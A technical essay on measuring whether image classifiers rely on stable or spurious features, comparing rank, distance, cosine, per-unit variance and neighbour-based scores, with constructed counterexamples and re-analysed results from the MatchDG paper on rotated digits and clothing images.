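Mahajan and colleagues do not state the pool, the rule for ties or the starting number in the appendix that defines their scores. MatchDG searches for partners only within a class, so the same-class pool is the natural reading. They evidently searched one domain at a time, because Perfect-Match reached an overlap of 78.2% on rotated digits. With five training angles, each image has four true partners, and if all four were in one pool, only one could come first and the overlap could not exceed 25%. The published results are compatible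 with ranks that start at either 0 or 1. Perfect-Match had a top-10 overlap of 95.5% and a mean rank of 1.84, and the lowest mean rank compatible with these two overlaps is about 1.62 if ranks start at 1 and 0.62 if they start at 0.

Mahajan and colleagues chose the last layer to score matched pairs for simplicity and because it performed well in their experiments. In a digit classifier, this layer holds only the ten class scores, so a change there can directly affect the prediction. But a poor rank there may only mean that the classifier has discarded the difference between two people's 4s, which it does not need to recognize the digit. An earlier layer holds more detail about the object, but later layers may ignore more of what it holds.

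MatchDG trains two networks. The first learns the pairs, and the second, starting from scratch, uses those pairs to learn to classify. On rotated digits, the mean rank (lower is better) was 18.6 for the pair-learning network, 39.6 for the classifier, and 27.4 for ordinary training (ERM). Only the classifier makes predictions, so its rank is the relevant one for reliance, and it was worse than ERM's. Mahajan and colleagues also decided when to stop training the pair-learning network by its top-10 overlap on validation images, using pairs they made by altering those images, so its good scores are partly a result of that selection.

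### Distances between partners

A simpler score, which needs no ranking, is the mean distance between partners. Perfect-Match penalises the same quantity. In the example, the three distances are 1, 3 and 2, so the mean is 2 and the mean squared distance is 14/3 ≈ 4.67.

Raw distance has no natural scale. If we halve every number in a representation and double the weights of the next layer, the predictions stay the same but the distances halve. A small distance may therefore mean that the partners are close to each other, or that all inputs have representations that are close together. Ranks do not change when we rescale the representation, but distances have to be divided by some measure of its overall scale.

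Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019), in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance*, divide by the distance to other images. For an image xᵢ and a transformed copy G(xᵢ), their score is

σᵢ = 1 − d(xᵢ, G(xᵢ)) / [(1/N) Σⱼ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)],

where d is the mean squared difference between two representations and the sum runs over all N images in the dataset. Identical representations of the two copies give 1. A score of 0 means that transforming an image moves it as far as swapping it for an average image from the dataset, and the score is negative if transforming it moves it further.

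With the domain 1 images as originals, σ is 0.97 for A, 0.34 for B and 0.88 for C, with an average of 0.73. C scores well even though B's image is closer to it than its own partner is, because A, far away at 0, raises the average in the denominator. The rank doesn't depend on how far away A is once A lies beyond the partner. So σ measures the size of the transformation's effect relative to typical differences between images, and it can be high even when near neighbours are thoroughly mixed up. The denominator also includes images of all classes, so well-separated classes raise σ even if the objects within each class are indistinguishable.

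Hernández-García and colleagues calculated σ for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with five random transformations. Their first network had trained on transformed images, but σ was no higher in any of its layers than for the raw pixels. A second network was trained the same way, but also had to minimise a ratio much like the one in the formula. As expected from that training, σ rose with depth, except in the last layer, where they think the classification objective dominates. The two networks classified about equally well, at 91.5% and 92.2%, so models with similar accuracy can have very different pair scores. The raw pixels make a good baseline because paired images are already closer than unpaired ones before any network processes them. For example, an upright 4 and the same 4 turned by 15 degrees share many dark pixels.

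### An untrained network that looks invariant

Biscione and Bowers use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They first average the similarity between an object's base view and its transformed view. Call this I, for invariance. They then average the similarity between the base view of one object and the transformed view of another, which they call U, for uniformity. Their Adjusted Invariance Metric is

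(I − U)/(1 − U).

The score is 1 if all views of an object have the same representation and different objects have different representations. It is 0 if the representations of two views of one object are no more alike than those of views of two different objects.

A test on an untrained network shows why the adjustment is useful. Biscione and Bowers put images through VGG11, a standard convolutional network, with random weights. Both I and U were high because the network mapped nearly all inputs to nearly the same output. The high I alone would have suggested that the network recognised each object in any pose, but the adjusted score correctly showed that it had no useful invariance.

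Trained networks can show a milder form of the same problem. Most networks trained only on untransformed objects had low values of both I and U, so they kept objects apart but treated a transformed object as a new one. In a few cases both values were fairly high. The adjusted score would be low in both situations, so reporting I and U separately helps to distinguish them.

The adjustment also becomes unstable as U approaches 1. It gives 0.5 when I is 0.95 and U is 0.90, and also when I is 0.9995 and U is 0.9990, but in the second case the score depends on differences in the fourth decimal place. If U is 1, the formula divides by zero.

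Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance are sensitive to different changes in the representations. Multiplying a representation by two changes its distances to other vectors but not its cosine with any of them. Adding the same large vector to all representations does the reverse. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to each coordinate gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which have a cosine above 0.99 but are the same distance apart as before.

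Biscione and Bowers argue for using the cosine rather than Euclidean distance, because changes in brightness or contrast alter the overall size of the activations, and a Euclidean score counts that as a loss of invariance. They say this is why Hernández-García and König found that trained networks are not very invariant. Biscione and Bowers's own formula also gave lower values with Euclidean distance, but it still clearly separated networks trained with transformations from those trained without. Whether the size of the activations should count depends on the later layers. Doubling all ten class scores of a digit classifier doesn't change the winning class but makes the model more confident, so a cosine score at the last layer would not detect a change in confidence that may matter to a doctor.

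Another of their results limits what any pair score can establish. Networks trained on one transformation and tested on another did no better than networks trained on none, except that training on brightness helped with contrast and vice versa. A good score on rotated pairs is therefore evidence about rotation, but it is little evidence about changes of size or viewpoint.

### Scoring one unit at a time

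A representation can be stable in some of its numbers and not in others. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues, 2023) scores each unit separately, where a unit is a single number that the network computes. A unit's values are arranged in a table with one row per object and one column per transformation. The average variance within the rows measures how much the transformations change the unit, and the average variance within the columns measures how much changing the object does. The normalised variance is the within-row average divided by the within-column average, so 0 means perfect invariance and 1 means that transforming an object changes the unit as much as replacing the object.

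In the example, the row variances are 0.5, 4.5 and 2, with a mean of 2.33. The column variances are 20.33 and 14.33, with a mean of 17.33. The ratio is 0.13, so by this measure the unit is fairly invariant.

A unit that never changes would have the ratio 0/0. Quiroga and colleagues assign it the value 1, so that a network that maps everything to one point is not scored as invariant. They set the ratio to infinity for a unit that changes with transformations but not with objects. This can happen at the edge of an image when all the objects are centred on a black background and a shift moves one of them into a corner that was black for every object before the shift.

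Variance is a poor summary when a unit responds to only some classes, because its values then form separate clusters. For such units, they offer a version that uses the average distance between all pairs of values. For convolutional layers, which apply the same filter at every position, they average the variances over all positions before taking the ratio, since ratios at single positions can vary widely.

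Quiroga and colleagues also review an older measure, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2009. It sets a threshold that a unit exceeds on 1% of inputs, then compares how often the unit exceeds it on transformed copies with how often it does in general. A network's score averages only its best-scoring units, because different groups of units may be invariant to different transformations. Quiroga and colleagues object that nothing justifies the 1% and that no rule determines how many units to keep.

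Unlike a single distance, scores for individual units show where in a network the invariance lies, but not which units matter for the prediction.

### Letting images from all domains compete

In the rank scores, all candidates come from another domain, so the scores can miss a change that moves every image in that domain by the same amount. For example, if each of the six images gets a second coordinate that is 0 in domain 1 and 10 in domain 2, the network now encodes the domain, and a later layer could use it. But every squared distance between the two domains grows by 100, so the order of the candidates and their ranks don't change.

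In *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) propose a test that mixes the domains. They apply t transformations, one of which leaves the image unchanged, to every image in a class and pool all the copies. For each image, they retrieve its t nearest neighbours and calculate the share that are copies of that image. They average this share within each class and then across classes. An image is always its own nearest neighbour, so the score usually lies between 1/t and 1. With five transformations, 20% is the worst result.

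In the example t is 2, and the images are at 0, 1, 5, 7, 8 and 9. Each original counts as one of its own two nearest neighbours. The other neighbour of A, at 0, is its partner, so A scores 1. The other neighbour of B, at 5, is C's image at 7, and the other neighbour of C, at 9, is B's image at 8, so B and C score ½ each. The average is 0.67, and the floor is 0.5. After we add the second coordinate, the nearest neighbour of each original, apart from itself, is another original, and the average drops to 0.5.

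| Score on the six images | Original | With domain coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Mean squared distance between partners | 4.67 | 104.67 |
| σ (Hernández-García and colleagues) | 0.73 | −3.68 |
| Neighbour test (Wang and colleagues) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Normalised variance (Quiroga and colleagues) | 0.13 | 0.13 and ∞ |

The last row has two values on the right because its representation has two units. The infinite value marks the unit that encodes the domain.

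Wang and colleagues adopted this test because their first, more obvious definition of invariance was awkward to use. That definition is the greatest distance between the distributions of the model's outputs under any two transformations. This distance has no upper limit, so it is hard to compare with an accuracy. Like class matching, it also fails to track individual objects, because it compares whole distributions. If objects A, B and C had representations 0, 5 and 9 in one domain and 5, 9 and 0 in the other, the distributions would be identical even though every object's representation had changed. Retrieving neighbours takes each object's identity into account.

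The contrastive loss, which MatchDG minimises while it learns its pairs, can also serve as a score. If s is the cosine similarity between partners and s₁, s₂ and so on are the similarities to other inputs, the loss for one pair is

−log [ e^(s/τ) / (e^(s/τ) + Σ e^(sᵢ/τ)) ].

The loss is low when an input is much more similar to its partner than to the other inputs. The temperature τ sets how much a given difference in similarity affects the loss. Suppose the partner has similarity 0.9 and two other inputs have 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is 0.13 with τ = 0.05, the value that Mahajan and colleagues used, and 0.82 with τ = 0.5. If all three similarities are equal, the loss is log 3, or 1.10, at any temperature. Losses are therefore comparable only at the same temperature and with the same number of other inputs. The formula is not specific to images, so one could apply it to a language model's representations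 of a sentence and its paraphrase.

The loss, like the rank, depends on which other inputs are included. MatchDG takes them only from other classes, so its loss can be very low even when the network cannot tell two 4s apart. With same-class inputs in the sum, the loss acts as a graded version of the rank, because it reflects how much more or less similar the partner is than the other inputs, and not only their order.

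### Comparing predictions instead

All the scores so far compare representations. Reliance concerns predictions, so the most direct check is to give the model both images of each pair and count how often it predicts the same class for both. This doesn't require a layer, a distance or a pool, and it works for models whose internals can't be inspected.

Agreement is a coarse measure. A model that labels every image a 4 has perfect agreement. Accurate models can differ only slightly in agreement. If a model is right 95% of the time in each of two domains, it is right on both images for at least 90% of the pairs, so its agreement must be between 90% and 100% whatever features it uses. Agreement also ignores confidence. A model that assigns 99% probability to a 4 in one image and 51% in the other counts as fully consistent, though a slightly larger rotation might change its answer.

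A stricter measure is worst-case accuracy, which Wang and colleagues call robustness. A model gets credit for an image only if it classifies every transformed copy correctly. Quiroga and colleagues report that other researchers plot accuracy against the size of the transformation, or measure how strong a transformation must be before the model fails. These measures require labels but not access to the model's representations.

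Scores based on a model's predictions can differ widely from scores based on its representations. Wang and colleagues trained networks on digits at 0 and 60 degrees and tested them at those angles and three in between. They ran the neighbour test on the networks' outputs. With rotated copies in the training data and no matching penalty, worst-case accuracy was 93.6% and the neighbour score was 58.3%. Adding a penalty based on cosine similarity left accuracy almost unchanged at 93.5% but lowered the neighbour score to 29.1%, not far above the floor of 20%. This may be because the penalty constrained only the directions of the output vectors, while the test measured distances between them, although Wang and colleagues report that using other distances barely changed the order of the methods. On CIFAR-10 photographs, a network that had never trained on rotated images had a worst-case accuracy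 of 15.3% and a neighbour score of 47.3%. Its outputs for copies of the same image were often close together, but it mislabelled at least one copy of most images.

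## Constructed cases where the scores mislead

In their privacy paper, Mahajan and colleagues interpret a lower mean rank as showing that a model has learned more stable features. We can test that interpretation on small invented representations, because we know exactly which features the model uses. The calculations below are our own illustrations, except for results credited to a named paper.

A score can fail to detect a model's reliance on spurious features, or falsely indicate such reliance in a model that has none.

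### A domain offset

In the six-image example, three 4s were at 0, 5 and 9 in domain 1 and at 1, 8 and 7 in domain 2. Adding a second coordinate that was 0 in domain 1 and 10 in domain 2 left the mean rank at 1.67.

In a much worse case, a model can have a perfect mean rank and still give different answers for the two images of every patient. Suppose a hospital sends most of its sick patients to scanner 2. A network might learn two coordinates, one that describes the lungs and is identical in both images of each patient, and one that is 0 for scanner 1 and 10 for scanner 2. Every partner then ranks first. But if the final layer uses only the second coordinate and reports pneumonia whenever it exceeds 5, the diagnosis depends entirely on the scanner.

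Not every offset escapes the ranks. Let a be the representation of an input, b_j that of candidate j before the shift, and c the shift that the second domain adds to all its images. Then

|a − b_j − c|² = |a − b_j|² + 2c·b_j − 2c·a + |c|².

Only the first two terms on the right depend on the candidate. The ranks therefore stay the same if c·b_j is equal for all candidates, that is, if the shift is perpendicular to the differences between candidates. If we instead add 10 to the existing coordinate, the images in domain 2 move to 11, 18 and 17. A's image is then the nearest to all three inputs, the partners rank 1, 3 and 2, and the mean rank rises to 2, the value expected by chance.

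A set of n candidates can differ along at most n − 1 independent directions, so a layer with at least n units always allows some shift that leaves the ranks unchanged. The ten class scores of a digit classifier allow far fewer such shifts when the pool holds hundreds of images.

The distance between partners does reveal the offset, but only when compared with a baseline. The mean squared distance between different 4s within domain 1 is 40.67. Between partners, it starts at 4.67, about a ninth of that baseline, and ends at 104.67, 2.6 times the baseline.

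Another remedy is to add the other images from the input's own domain to the pool, as in the neighbour test of Wang and colleagues. With all five other images as candidates, the mean rank in the six-image example is still 1.67 before we add the second coordinate. Afterwards it is 3.67, worse than the chance level of 3, because both same-domain candidates now always rank ahead of the partner.

This mixed pool only works when the offset is large compared with the distances between objects. With an offset of 1 instead of 10, the mean rank stays at 1.67 and the mean squared distance rises only from 4.67 to 5.67. A final layer with a large weight on that coordinate could still base its answer on the offset. The normalised variance of Quiroga and colleagues is infinite for a unit that varies only with the domain, however small the offset, but a network can spread the offset over many units that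 also carry other information. A linear probe trained to predict the domain would find the offset even then, but that wouldn't show that the classifier uses it.

### Class collapse

A digit classifier that uses only shape could map every 4 to one point and every 7 to another. Its predictions would never change with the angle, and the distance between partners would be zero. But all the 4s would tie, so the partner's expected rank would be at chance, or 100.5 among 200 candidates. Judged by its mean rank, the model would appear to have learned nothing stable.

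Ordinary training can push networks towards such a state. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied three kinds of convolutional network on seven image collections, including MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They kept training long after the networks had stopped misclassifying the training images. The last-layer activations, which are the inputs to the final linear classifier, shrank towards a single point for each class. The class means, measured from their common centre, became equally long and equally far apart in angle. With C classes, the cosine between any two of them approached −1/(C − 1), or −0.11 for ten classes, which is the widest separation that C equally spaced directions allow. The networks also came closer to assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean.

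Mahajan and colleagues use the class scores as the representation. These are a linear function of the activations, so they collapse too if the activations do. (Neural collapse is unrelated to model collapse, in which generative models deteriorate through feedback from their own output, as *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) explains.)

We can't tell from collapse which features separate the classes. If a scanner mark agrees perfectly with the label in training, one network could separate the classes by anatomy and another by the mark. Both could map each class to a single point, and would then have a chance-level mean rank on their training images.

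Papyan and colleagues found that as collapse progressed, networks became more accurate on new images and more robust to adversarial noise, meaning small changes designed to fool a network. But *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes several settings in which more collapse on the training images went with worse performance, both on new data of the same kind and when the network was reused for other tasks. So whether a network shows collapse is not a reliable guide to the features it uses.

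Collapse can also be partial. According to *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), it begins before the training error reaches zero and advances gradually afterwards, so the mean rank may depend on how long a network trained. Papyan and colleagues trained for 350 epochs, or passes through the data, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Mahajan and colleagues trained the classifiers for at most 25 epochs in their main comparison on the rotated versions. They found that ordinary training alone did not bring matched images together even once the training error was zero, so their ERM models had evidently not collapsed completely.

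Random-Match is more likely to cause collapse, because with enough random same-class pairs its penalty reaches zero only when all images of a class have the same representation. In the privacy paper, Random-Match had higher accuracy in unseen domains than ERM or IRM but a worse mean rank. Mahajan and colleagues took the worse rank as a sign that Random-Match doesn't learn stable features, but it may instead have stopped distinguishing between different people's 4s. We can't tell from the mean rank which explanation is right.

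The mean rank can also mislead when a class partially collapses. Dividing every number in the six-image example by 1,000 makes the 4s nearly coincide but leaves the mean rank at 1.67. If the 7s lie at 100, the mean distance between partners is 0.002, or 0.002% of the gap between the classes. At that scale, a good or bad rank reflects differences that hardly affect the classification.

The best remedy is to report three distances alongside the rank: between partners, between different objects of the same class, and between classes. If objects of the same class are tiny distances apart compared with the distance between classes, the rank is a poor measure of reliance. It also helps to score images that the network did not train on. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* shows that a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs collapsed on its training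 images but not on test images, so test images preserve more of the differences between objects for the rank to measure.

### A cue that stays with the object

Suppose ten hospitals each use two scanners and print their own mark on every lung image. The scanners are the domains, so a patient's two images always carry the same mark. A model represents only the mark.

If the pool contains 200 patients of the same class, 20 from each hospital, the true partner ties with 19 other images and ranks ahead of the rest. Its expected rank is (20 + 1)/2 = 10.5, compared with 100.5 by chance. The normalised rank is 0.05, although the model has learned nothing about the disease. In general, with a pool of n images and H equally common marks, the expected rank is (n/H + 1)/2. If a technician wrote a different number on each patient's images, every partner would rank first.

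Adding such a cue to a representation can improve nearly every score at once. In the six-image example, let a second coordinate be 0 for both images of A, 20 for both of B and 40 for both of C:

| Score | Original | With the object's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Mean squared distance between partners | 4.67 | 4.67 |
| σ (Hernández-García and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Neighbour test (Wang and colleagues) | 0.67 | 1.00 |

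Comparing the predictions for the two images doesn't help either, because a model that bases its diagnosis on the mark gives both images the same diagnosis. The mark is useful in training if some hospitals treat more severe cases, but relying on it can cause errors when the model is used at a new hospital or when the original hospitals start to treat different patients. Collecting more pairs of the same kind would not reveal this reliance, because the mark never changes within a pair.

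One remedy is to restrict the candidates to patients from the same hospital. A model that represents only the mark still has an expected rank of 10.5, but that is chance level in a pool of 20. A model that represents anatomy can do much better. We can match candidates on several suspected cues, such as hospital, age and sex, though each additional cue makes the pool smaller.

We can also change the pairs so that the mark differs within each one, either by pairing a patient's scans from two hospitals or by covering the mark in one image. The mark then makes the partner harder to find. The most direct check is to replace one hospital's mark with another's and see whether the diagnosis changes. All these remedies require somebody to suspect the mark first, so matched pairs don't entirely remove the need to list features.

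### Easy distractors in a published test

The other candidates in a pool are often called distractors. In *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ke, Didolkar and colleagues (2021) report a case where easy distractors made the rank scores look far too good. They studied world models, networks that predict how a scene changes after an action. In one of their environments, the scene contains five objects, each with one of five colours. Changing the colour of one object can change the colours of others, according to a fixed graph of causes and effects.

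A world model converts the current image into a representation and predicts the representation of the next image. Ke and colleagues ranked the representation of the actual next image among a large store of other states by its Euclidean distance from the prediction. They reported how often it came first and its mean reciprocal rank. The pair here is a prediction and an actual outcome rather than two images of one object, but the scores work the same way.

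At first, the objects started each episode at random positions. The rank scores were almost perfect, but the models did poorly when used to choose actions that would reproduce a target arrangement of colours. Ke and colleagues traced the discrepancy to the distractors, very few of which had the same objects in the same positions as the correct state. A model could therefore find the correct state from shapes and positions alone, without learning which colours affect which. Like the hospital mark, position was the same within a pair but different for almost every other candidate.

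They then kept the positions fixed across episodes, so that states differed only in colour. The rank scores fell sharply, while performance on the task improved. In the simplest causal graph, the one-step prediction of an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images) ranked first in 21% of cases, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.30. Yet the autoencoder reached a target one step away in 59% of trials, compared with 23% for random actions and 75% for repeating the action that had produced the target.

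Ke and colleagues concluded that the models could not learn the causal structure. That conclusion seems too strong for this graph, because a model with a 59% success rate must have learned something about the effects of its actions. Colours also change partly at random, so even a perfect model could not always predict the next state, and its rank scores would be well below 100%.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the candidate pool. Ke and colleagues trained separate models for random and fixed positions, so the models changed along with the distractors. Scoring one trained model against an easy pool and a hard pool would separate the two effects. For matched images, this would require no further training.

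The number of distractors also affects the scores, and correcting for it does not always settle a comparison. For ERM on rotated clothing images, Mahajan and colleagues found that the true partner came first 8.7% of the time with 2,000 training images per domain, but only 2.1% with 10,000. If the same-class pools hold 200 and 1,000 images, chance is 0.5% and 0.1%, so the true partner came first about 17 times as often as chance in the smaller experiment and 21 times as often in the larger one. The larger experiment looks better by that measure, but its normalised rank was worse (0.22 against 0.18). Comparing models on the same images and the same pool is therefore safest.

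### A feature that the final layer ignores

In the last case, the representation encodes something that changes between domains, but the final layer does not use it. Let the first coordinate describe shape and take the values 0, 5 and 9 for A, B and C in both domains. Let the second describe brightness, with values 0, 20 and 40 in domain 1 and 40, 0 and 20 in domain 2. The squared distances are:

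| Input in domain 1 | to A (0, 40) | to B (5, 0) | to C (9, 20) | Partner's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0, 0) | 1,600 | 25 | 481 | 3 |
| B (5, 20) | 425 | 400 | 16 | 2 |
| C (9, 40) | 81 | 1,616 | 400 | 2 |

The mean rank is 2.33, which is worse than chance, and the mean squared distance between partners is 800. But if the final layer uses only shape, the two images of each object always get the same prediction, so both scores give a false alarm.

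If we now replace the final layer with one that uses only brightness, the representation and every score computed from it stay the same, but the predictions depend entirely on a feature that changes between domains. A score that doesn't depend on the final layer therefore can't distinguish these two models, whichever distance or candidate pool we choose.

We can fix this by measuring only the differences that affect the prediction. If the final layer is linear with weights W, we can compare WΦ(x) for the two images instead of Φ(x). This removes differences along directions that W maps to zero and amplifies those along directions with large weights. Mahajan and colleagues do this automatically when they use the class scores as the representation.

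Even class scores contain a direction that does not affect the prediction. A classifier normally turns its scores z₁, z₂ and so on into probabilities with the softmax formula,

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change. But adding 10 to each of ten scores moves the representation a distance of √1,000, or about 32. Subtracting the average score from each of the ten before measuring distances prevents this false alarm.

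A model can also rank its predictions well but do poorly when its representation is used for a task. Ke and colleagues tested this in an environment where heavier blocks push lighter ones and a block's shade shows its weight. With three blocks, they compared two models on predictions ten steps ahead and on reaching a target arrangement that ten random actions had produced. A model with a separate network for each block ranked its prediction first 91% of the time but reached the target in only 7% of trials. A graph neural network, which models interactions between pairs of blocks, ranked its prediction first 72% of the time and reached the target in 66% of trials. The graph network's results varied greatly between training runs, with standard deviations of about 40 percentage points, so its advantage is uncertain. The first model still shows a large gap between ranking and task success, though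 some of that gap may come from the planner, which chose each action with a separately trained network that predicted the reward.

To test a classifier's predictions, one changes a known feature and measures how much the predictions change. Mahajan and colleagues do this on a synthetic dataset by randomising the spurious feature. But a finding that one classifier does not rely on a feature applies only to that classifier. If someone keeps the representation and trains a new final layer for another disease, the new layer may use the brightness that the old one did not, and the warning from the mean rank would then be justified.

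### Which score catches which failure

Checking rank and distance together reveals the domain offset, which gives good ranks but large distances, and class collapse, which gives chance-level ranks but tiny distances. It cannot reveal a cue that stays with the object, because a model that relies on such a cue gets the same good ranks and small distances as one that relies on the right features.

| Case | Mean rank, candidates from the other domain | Mean rank with same-domain candidates added | Distance between partners | Agreement between predictions | Best remedy |
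|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain offset in a separate direction | Misses it | Catches it if it is large | Catches it | Catches it if it changes the answer | Report distance with rank and add same-domain candidates |
| Class collapse on the right feature | False alarm | False alarm | Correct | Correct | Report distances within and between classes; score unseen images |
| Cue that stays with the object | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Use candidates that share the cue, or change the cue and test the predictions |
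| Changing feature that the final layer ignores | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm | Correct | Compare class scores after subtracting their average; test the predictions |

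## Experiments with rotated digits and clothing images

In their matching paper, Mahajan and colleagues reported their classifiers' accuracy on rotated images in one table and the ranks in several others. On digits, a classifier that was more accurate at unseen angles than an ordinarily trained one was worse at keeping true partners close together. The paper does not discuss this result, which appears only when the tables are compared.

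### The benchmark

The digits came from MNIST and the clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images in ten classes. Mahajan and colleagues rotated every image by 0 to 90 degrees in steps of 15. They trained on the five angles from 15 to 75 degrees and tested on 0 and 90 degrees together, because the extreme angles are the hardest. The training set had 2,000 images per angle for digits and 10,000 for clothing. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, from random weights. Every result is an average over three runs. They chose the classifiers' settings and stopping points using extra images at the training angles, without using the test angles.

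The angle does not predict the label here, because every class appears at every training angle in about the same proportions. In the coloured digits, by contrast, a network could score well by using colour alone. A network that fails at 90 degrees may still have learned an unstable feature, such as a slanting stroke to identify a 1, which stops working when the 1 lies flat. But it may also fail simply because that angle was not in its training data. Accuracy on this benchmark is therefore only indirect evidence about the features a model relies on.

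### How MatchDG learns its pairs

MatchDG is meant for data whose true pairs are unknown. It requires only the class and domain of each input, and it assumes that two inputs of the same class have more similar causal features than two inputs of different classes. Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the two-variable example from the theory violates this assumption. In that example, objects with x_c = 3 and x_c = 0 both belong to class 1, but the object at 0 is much closer to an object at −0.1, which belongs to class 0. Even when the assumption holds, it does not identify which image of the same class is the true partner.

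The algorithm has these steps:

1. For each class, take the domain with the most images of that class as the base. Give every image in it a random partner of the same class from each other domain.
2. Train a network with the contrastive loss, which brings partners together and pushes images of other classes away.
3. Every few epochs, replace each partner with the nearest image of the same class in that domain, measured by Euclidean distance between the current representations.
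4. When training stops, match the images once more and keep these pairs.
5. Train a second network from scratch to classify, with a penalty on the distance between the paired images. On both rotated datasets the penalty had a weight of 0.1.

Suppose the algorithm first pairs a 4 at 15 degrees with another person's 4 at 30 degrees. Training pulls their representations together and pushes both away from that of a 7. If the first 4's own image at 30 degrees ends up closer, the next update corrects the pair. The loss does not directly reward choosing the true partner, so the method depends on the network representing two images of the same handwritten digit more similarly than images of two different handwritten digits.

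Mahajan and colleagues trained the first network for up to 50 epochs, stopping early based on its top-10 overlap on altered validation images. This stopping rule does not use the true partners, but if the alterations included rotation, the validation pairs would closely resemble true ones.

Nearest-neighbour matching can also give several images the same partner and leave others with none. Each batch included random images from all training angles so that the second network was trained on every image. These random images contributed only to the classification loss.

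They kept the two networks separate so that the classification loss would not interfere with learning the pairs. They cite an appendix where, they say, the separate approach finds more true partners than optimising both goals at once. But that appendix includes no version of MatchDG that learns its pairs and classifies at the same time, so the benefit of separating them is untested there.

### The pairs it found

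The table gives the first network's scores. The last column is not in the paper. It again assumes a pool of one class at one angle, which is about 200 of 2,000 images and 1,000 of 10,000. A value of 0.5 is chance level.

| Images per angle | Starting pairs | Overlap | Top-10 overlap | Mean rank | Normalised rank (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 digits | Random, never updated | 12.3% | 37.9% | 37.8 | 0.18 |
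| 2,000 digits | Random, updated (MatchDG) | 28.9% | 64.2% | 18.6 | 0.09 |
| 2,000 digits | True, updated | 47.4% | 83.8% | 6.2 | 0.03 |
| 2,000 clothing | Random, updated (MatchDG) | 38.5% | 71.2% | 15.9 | 0.07 |
| 2,000 clothing | True, updated | 69.5% | 91.9% | 3.3 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 clothing | Random, never updated | 7.7% | 23.8% | 153.9 | 0.15 |
| 10,000 clothing | Random, updated (MatchDG) | 17.9% | 43.1% | 89.0 | 0.09 |
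| 10,000 clothing | True, updated | 56.2% | 87.2% | 7.3 | 0.01 |

Updating the pairs more than doubled the overlap on both digits and clothing. Without updates, the network's mean rank on digits was worse than ERM's 27.4.

MatchDG's mean rank on clothing jumps from 15.9 to 89.0, but most of the jump disappears after normalisation, as it did for ERM. The normalised values are 0.07 and 0.09, and the value for digits is also 0.09. If the inference about the pool is right, MatchDG found partners about equally well in all three cases.

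The top-10 overlap also depends on the size of the pool. In their abstract, Mahajan and colleagues report an overlap of over 50% on both datasets. That holds for digits and for the smaller clothing set, but the overlap was 43.1% with 10,000 clothing images per angle. The lower figure is arguably more impressive, since chance would be about 1% in the larger pool and 5% in the smaller.

Even when the network began with the true pairs of digits, fewer than half were still correct after the updates. The contrastive loss may be partly responsible, since it does not push apart 4s written by different people.

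### The more accurate classifier ranked partners worse

Of MatchDG's networks, only the second makes predictions, and its ranks are in the paper's appendix. In the slides for their talk on the paper, Mahajan and colleagues put the first network's ranks next to ERM's under the heading "Stable Features", which makes MatchDG look clearly better. The next table combines the second network's ranks with the accuracies. The clothing results are for 10,000 images per angle, and the last column is again based on the inferred pool.

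| Images | Classifier | Accuracy at 0° and 90° | Overlap | Top-10 overlap | Mean rank | Normalised rank (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | ERM | 93.0% | 15.8% | 48.8% | 27.4 | 0.13 |
| Digits | Random-Match | 93.4% | 2.2% | 13.5% | 75.5 | 0.37 |
| Digits | MatchDG | 95.1% | 17.7% | 41.8% | 39.6 | 0.19 |
| Digits | Perfect-Match | 96.0% | 78.2% | 95.5% | 1.84 | 0.00 |
| Clothing | ERM | 77.9% | 2.1% | 11.1% | 224.3 | 0.22 |
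| Clothing | Random-Match | 77.0% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 420.0 | 0.42 |
| Clothing | MatchDG | 80.9% | 1.8% | 8.5% | 296.5 | 0.30 |
| Clothing | Perfect-Match | 81.6% | 9.2% | 30.5% | 114.7 | 0.11 |

On digits, the MatchDG classifier was 2.1 points more accurate than ERM, but its mean rank was 12.2 places worse. Both gaps are more than three times the standard deviation across runs, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain them. MatchDG's overlap was slightly better than ERM's because it ranked the true partner first a little more often, but when it missed, the partner tended to be further down the ranking. On clothing, MatchDG was 3 points more accurate than ERM but did worse on all three scores.

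On digits, Random-Match was 0.4 points more accurate than ERM, a small difference with only three runs, but its mean rank was worse, at almost three times ERM's. On clothing, it was less accurate and worse at ranking, so the two measures agree there.

Accuracy and mean rank put the three methods other than ERM in the same order on both datasets, with Perfect-Match first, then MatchDG, then Random-Match. Unlike them, ERM has no matching penalty. Only 28.9% of the digit pairs and 17.9% of the clothing pairs that MatchDG passed to its classifier were true matches. The rest push the representation towards class collapse, as random pairs do, which can worsen the rank without harming classification. This is our reading of the tables, and the paper does not test it. If it is right, mean rank is a poor basis for comparing models trained with and without a matching penalty.

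Random-Match came closest to chance. Its mean rank was 75.5 on digits and 420.0 on clothing, while an uninformative representation would have mean ranks of about 100.5 and 500.5. It still kept some information about the object, since it ranked the true partner first four to five times as often as guessing would. The pool sizes are inferred, which affects these comparisons with chance but not the order of the models on the same images.

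### Whether the tables are comparable

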